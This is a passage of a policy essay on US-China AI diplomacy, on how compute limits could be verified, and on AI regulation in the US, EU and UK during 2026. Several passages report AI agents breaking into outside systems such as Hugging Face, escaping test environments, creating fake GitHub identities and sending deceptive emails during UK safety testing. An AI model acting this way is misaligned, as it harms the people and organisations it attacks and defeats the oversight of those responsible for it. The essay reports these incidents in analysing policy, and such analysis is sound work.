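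The threat also has to be believable. The United States already restricts chips, rented compute and access to its models, and enforcing those limits properly would hurt China. But a threat works only if the country making it can also choose not to carry it out. If Congress writes the chip controls into law, a president has less to offer in return. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place even during negotiations, so under his plan a deal would make China safer but wouldn't ease the controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as caught between trading the controls away and enforcing them robustly, and predicts that it will end up somewhere in the middle. That could be the worst position for bargaining, because the United States would put too little pressure on China and offer it too little relief.

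Relief from chip export controls may also be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. To protect demand for Chinese chips, Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved. Access to data centres abroad would probably be a better offer, because Chinese companies use far more compute there than they got from licensed H200s.

### What inspectors could check

Neither government will slow down just because the other promises to. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that they don't need to trust each other if a pact sets shared warning signs and brakes that both can enforce. Each would still need to be confident that the other was constrained too.

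The agreement has to be specific enough to check, such as "no training run above 10^27 operations" rather than "keep AI under human control". In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, including Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh, discuss how to turn broad goals into claims that can be checked. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

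Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think that within about a year the American government could start checking where AI chips are, who uses them and for what purpose, to enforce its export controls. They think the same methods could later help to monitor an international agreement. The purpose is the hardest to check, because a chip that runs a model for customers looks much like one that trains a new model.

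*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes one way to answer it:

1. The inspector records all the data that enters and leaves a data centre, and keeps a time-stamped hash of it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but does not reveal what the data was.
2. The operator declares which jobs the machines ran.
3. The inspector later picks some of these jobs, and the operator has to show that they match the recorded traffic.

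If everything matches, the operator was not running undeclared jobs. The method does not require chips that both governments trust, which is useful when one would suspect a back door in the other's hardware. But it only provides evidence of what ran, and someone still has to decide whether each job broke the agreement.

Inspectors are much more likely to catch a big violation than a small one. Suppose they check *n* randomly chosen chip-hours and recognise a forbidden job whenever they see one. If such jobs use a share *f* of the data centre's time, then

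chance of catching one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 300 checks, there is a 95% chance of catching a training run that uses 1% of the time, but only a 3% chance of catching an experiment that uses 0.01%. A rule on large training runs is therefore much easier to verify than a rule on research. This is a problem for the agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts both the scale of training and dangerous research, while leaving today's AI applications available. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to verify the limits on research, and concedes that publishing verification methods could also teach people how to evade them.

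Inspectors also cannot check a data centre they do not know about. Suppose China hid about 66,000 chips, a tenth of the number that smugglers had probably brought in by the end of 2025. At 25% utilisation, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten weeks, but matching the training compute of GPT-6 Astra would take almost two years. If they were all in one place, they would draw more than 80 megawatts even before cooling. So a hidden stock of that size would not let China overtake the frontier through computing power alone, though it could support a good deal of research. China would likewise worry that the United States, which has many more chips, was hiding some of its own.

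Compute records also cannot reveal a better algorithm or stolen model weights on a hard drive. The two governments would have to keep lowering any limit on training compute as algorithms improved.

### From the state visit to "joint guardrails"

Actual diplomacy has been far more modest. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart official talks on AI safety, which had stopped for two years. China listed the dialogue as a formal result, but the US issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

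The dialogue began around Xi's state visit to Washington in September. On 26 September the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned another round of AI talks for November. The channel doesn't slow AI development in either country, but it could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent's actions for a deliberate attack. That is a real danger now that agents have broken into outside systems on their own.

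That same day Trump told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes". He preferred not to cooperate with China on AI because "we're leading by a lot" (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). Three days later he said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). He then announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies instead (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)).

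Trump had softened by November. At a summit in Shenzhen on the 19th he opposed global rules on AI, while Xi asked both countries to address the technology's security risks together (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). But the next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent added that both wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. Nobody has yet explained what the guardrails are, and China's record of the meeting is short and gives few details, jacquesthibs notes. Trump's two remarks are compatible, since he can oppose global rules and still want a private arrangement with Xi.

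In public, China has asked for cooperation more consistently than the United States has. That is easy for the country that is behind. Beijing gives up little by talking, and it might win some relief from chip controls or at least make Washington look reckless. Trump refused in September on the grounds that America was ahead, and the country that is ahead has more to lose from a deal that ends in parity.

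### Signs of willingness

The most useful evidence would be a step that a government would not take if it meant to race on. China could, for example, extend its coming AI law to models that companies use internally and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, backed by the power to stop a training run. The content rules show that Beijing can make its companies wait. Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the two countries share ways of testing for the most dangerous capabilities, since this research is newer in China. If Beijing agreed and then published a Chinese model's failures, that would be stronger evidence than another speech.

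For the United States, the clearest sign would be a law that binds its own developers. A president with only a voluntary accord cannot promise Xi that American labs will slow down, because any lab can leave the accord. Lifland and colleagues, whose earlier plan put an international agreement first, now think it may be better to start with rules at home and extend them abroad. A domestic law would also answer Ma's charge that American companies want only others to stop. It might be popular, since an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast (josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Washington could also name a chip restriction it would lift in return for verified Chinese limits.

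The incident channel will be an early test of both governments. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes permanent working groups of technical officials, company representatives and security experts, modelled partly on the two countries' military talks about encounters at sea, and a joint review after each incident. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a system in the other, the government of the agent's home country can report it promptly or wait for the victim to find out. After that, each government could let the other's inspectors count the chips in a single data centre. The count would reveal few secrets, and a government that refused it would be unlikely to accept inspections of its frontier labs.

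## How governments have weighed innovation against security

No federal law requires American companies to test frontier models before release, let alone slow the development of new ones, so a president negotiating with Beijing would have little restraint to offer. Washington has repeatedly considered such rules since 2023, and officials have usually cited American leadership in AI both when adding rules and when removing them.

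### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

President Biden's order of October 2023 treated safety and leadership as compatible. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), promises to address AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits" and presents responsible innovation and competition as ways for the United States to lead. It placed modest requirements on frontier developers, who had to report large training runs and share their safety test results.

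Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed an order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He now cited leadership as a reason to have fewer rules. But Biden's order cannot have held companies back by much. It contained no waiting period, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had estimated that the proposed quarterly reports would take each company 333 hours a year. The repeal mainly meant that the government was no longer told what companies were about to train.

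The AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 federal actions. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, but also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. CIO Dive reports that at the launch Trump said America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". That day he barred federal agencies from buying AI with a "partisan bias". This condition had nothing to do with China, and it shows the administration did not object to every demand on AI companies.

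### The attempts to override state laws

With Biden's order gone, most new rules for AI developers came from the states. In the summer of 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, it would have "virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and replaced it with nothing". The institute expects that any later attempt will have to include real federal rules.

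Trump tried again in November, demanding "one Federal Standard" and warning that China would otherwise catch up easily. A leaked draft executive order described California's SB 53 as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. The order he signed in December aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to WLF (2026), a legal foundation.

Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the December order told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states. By June 2026 this effort had stalled in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The department did join a suit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. If competitiveness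 was the concern, Colorado's law was a sensible target because it burdens businesses that use AI. It is much harder to argue that SB 53 helps China, since it requires a few rich developers to publish documents.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Within six months of that leaked draft, the White House was preparing safety measures of its own. In April 2026, Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security holes in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the alarm this caused in Washington and Silicon Valley.

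Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune (2026)). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) cites reports that David Sacks had phoned him to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt America against China. Scheduling may also have played a part, as some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend.

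Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the terms:

- **Coverage.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
- **Access.** Developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". They choose those partners together with the government.
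- **Defence.** Agencies must strengthen their own systems and set up a clearing house with industry to find and repair software flaws.
- **Legal force.** Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

The order's stated purpose combines security with "global AI dominance". Competition with China probably helped to weaken the order, though it did not prevent it. CGTN reports that the original draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while companies wanted 14. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, welcomed the order but said the government also needed the power to block dangerous systems.

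In early August, officials presented the detailed framework to a handful of companies at the White House but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but leaves both terms vague. Open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, appear to fall outside it. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and their own employees would have only limited access to it during the review.

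That last condition matters for the contest with China, because it could turn a delay in release into a delay in research. If researchers have to go back to an older model during the review, the company loses research time, as in the earlier example of a 60-day test. For each model it submits, the loss would be:

| Length of review | New model makes research 20% faster | New model doubles research speed |
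|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 5 days | 15 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

If AI speeds up research by 20%, the difference between the companies' 14 days and the government's 30 is less than three days of research for each model. But if AI did much more of the research, a company with two models a year would lose three months under the original 90 days, which is a large part of the American lead by most estimates.

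The framework's effect on releases is unknown, because outsiders cannot see which models the government has reviewed. The clearest delay of the autumn came when OpenAI itself chose to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Critics disagree about whether the framework does too little or too much. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation in effect argued on X that a secret rulebook cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

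The law firm King & Spalding reports that the White House denied conducting any oversight of models, saying it would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". But a company may not feel free to decline, and has good reason to volunteer, after seeing how the administration treated a competitor. The administration had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes (Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*).

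### The White House Accord

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the month after Trump signed the order. By September Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, and Amodei and Altman had called for slower development. Trump responded on 29 September with another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia.

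Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
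4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

The first layer reflects the summer's incidents. Companies are asked to stop their models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The layer also covers training, which the June order hardly addresses. This is an improvement because a review shortly before release would have missed OpenAI's agents.

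Every report under the Accord goes to the company's own board, and a company that ignores its auditor breaks no law. Trump called the document "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The Accord says Congress might eventually turn its measures into law. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had asked for a speed limit and a cap on research. The Accord contains neither, but he signed it and called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day, Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

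On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. This gave AI oversight to officials who work largely in secret, as did the NSA's role in the June order. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had argued in August that oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

### Two bills in Congress

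Trahan had a bill that would do this. In June 2026 she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft included a three-year override of state laws on AI development, which had already drawn Trahan considerable criticism (Roll Call (2026)). On 23 July they introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The two texts set almost the same danger threshold of about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. They differ mainly in who judges whether a model has reached it. The table draws on the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for FRONTIER, and on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s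 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) for Anthropic's draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Organisations with a licence from the Commerce Department | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Warning of imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, whose order the company can then challenge | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
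| What a block can cover | Development, internal use and deployment | Release or use |
| State law | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar laws, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Stricter standards later | Commerce can write some of them | Only Congress can |

Licensing matters because the developer hires its own evaluator in both bills, and the risk of losing a licence gives the evaluator a reason to be strict. If anyone can register, evaluators may compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit, as the lawyer Charlie Bullock warned. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again can still go easy on a client.

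FRONTIER also applies its duties in tiers. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years must undergo annual audits. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would need a licensed evaluator with permanent access. The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a demanding test in theory but leaves much to the evaluator's opinion.

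The power to block works in opposite order in the two bills. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary can act on a preliminary finding for 45 days and then issue a final order for 90. The Secretary would need a fresh finding after those 135 days, or about four and a half months, which is as long as the lowest estimates of the American lead. A block of that length would be disastrous for the company but less harmful to the national lead, since other American companies could carry on. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, about three quarters of the daily revenue of the smallest company in the top tier.

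Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win in court before it could block a model, and the company could presumably keep offering the model in the meantime. The judge would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of not blocking. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who pointed this out, thinks the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

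Anthropic has an obvious reason to be cautious, since a company that the administration has already tried to punish will not want a cabinet secretary to be able to suspend its products. FRONTIER offers some protection by requiring the Secretary to justify a suspension order at a hearing, report it to Congress and defend it in federal court. Hashim also credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research.

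Still, the draft falls short of what the company said it wanted. In June Amodei proposed that the government authorise and inspect evaluators, and that it have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said those ideas "go far beyond" anything under serious consideration in Washington. By October the company's text was weaker than a bill already before Congress. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft only translated the June ideas into legal language, and that the proposals on pacing were too new to include (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised to revise the language on state law. The following month Amodei called for an agency that could block even internal training runs.

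FRONTIER's sponsors also cite competition with China, but to argue for rules. Obernolte says the bill will keep the United States the global leader, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, says that both innovation and guardrails are needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Nothing in the bill would obviously slow research unless the Secretary uses the emergency power. The bill does not seem to override a state cap on research compute, like the one in California's SB 27. The three-year freeze in the longer draft is more likely to stop such a cap.

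Congress has made slow progress on regulating AI at home. After the attack on Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing AI agents and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Members agree more easily on restricting China than on restricting American companies, and three chip bills are in the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

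### Europe's binding rules and their delay

Unlike the US federal government, the European Union has a binding law on frontier models. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, its provider must normally also test it for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not require providers to get approval before releasing a model.

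For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in Europe and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may soon make its first serious use of these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had got out of test environments and attacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, neither the Act nor America's June order covers this internal work.

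While these powers were coming into force, the EU relaxed another part of the same law, its rules for "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days before that date and postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

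The Commission's practical reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. The other reason was competitiveness, and the pressure had been building for more than a year. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. That September Mario Draghi, whose report on Europe's economy had blamed overlapping technology laws, called for a pause on the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer.

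The form of the delay suggests that competitiveness mattered a good deal. The Commission first proposed to start the duties soon after the standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. The amendment fixed the dates instead, so companies get the whole delay even if the standards are ready early. But the amendment also tightened the rules by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of real people.

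"Competitiveness" also means something different in Brussels, because Europe has no lead in frontier models to protect. The delay helps hospitals, banks and manufacturers that want to use AI, but not the companies that train frontier models. If Jeffrey Ding is right about the value of wide adoption, the EU chose the right rules to postpone, at least for growth. In the meantime, people rejected by an unfair hiring system will have less protection.

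### Britain puts international principles first

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won the election, but no bill followed. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed a bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. That month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

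Andy Burnham, now prime minister, has raised the risk again but has not committed to a law. On 30 November 2026 he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that people must always stay in control of it. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September.

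Britain has a reasonable case for this order. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a strict British law might only lead them to release their models elsewhere, whereas the G20 includes both countries. But G20 members can sign principles without changing anything, and Trump opposed global rules on AI less than two weeks before Burnham's speech. A domestic law would at least give other governments a working example, and it would have some practical effect because London is home to much of Google DeepMind's research.

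Britain's real influence comes from its institute, which tests leading American models. In July 2026 the models it was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. It then began building tighter controls for its tests. Disclosing these incidents gives Britain some credibility when it asks others to disclose theirs.

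### Do the reasons match the actions?

The United States is the clearest case of a government that loosened rules at home while keeping controls abroad. Trump repealed Biden's reporting requirements but left most of the chip controls in place. This is consistent if the aim is to stay ahead of China. His approval of H200 sales is harder to reconcile with that aim. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, that is the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, or nearly 5% of the compute China probably had at the end of 2025. A government concerned only with staying ahead would have kept Biden's light reporting requirements and blocked the chip sales.

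The treatment of Anthropic is also inconsistent with putting competition with China first. Platformer reports that some officials were trying to remove the company's models from government over six months while others were trying to give agencies more access to Mythos. If losing to China is the worst outcome, it makes little sense to deny federal agencies a leading American model. Competition is a real motive in Washington, but business interests and personal quarrels also decide policy, and officials rarely cite those.

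The EU kept the duties that fall mostly on American companies and postponed the ones that fall on its own businesses. Chip controls likewise put most of their burden on foreigners, though Nvidia bears some of it too. China is a partial exception because it makes its own companies wait for registration, though mainly to control what people read. Governments seem most willing to impose a rule when most of the burden falls on another country's industry, which is a reason to doubt that any of them will slow its own leading companies without strong pressure.

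Incidents have provided some of that push. Mythos led an administration that had dismissed catastrophic risk to ask for early access to models, even though it had postponed the order because of China a few days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face led to the inclusion of unauthorised hacking in the Accord and may lead to Europe's first investigations of frontier companies. So far, neither incident has created a binding federal duty or changed what happens to a company that refuses American officials' requests.

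Voters appear to want more than this. Besides the AP-NORC finding that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, a 2025 Gallup survey for the think tank SCSP found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found the same year that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it. Gallup asked about slower development but not about China taking the lead, which Johnson and Trump say would result. Support might fall if the question included that risk, and it might also depend on whether people thought America's lead would shrink by a week or disappear.
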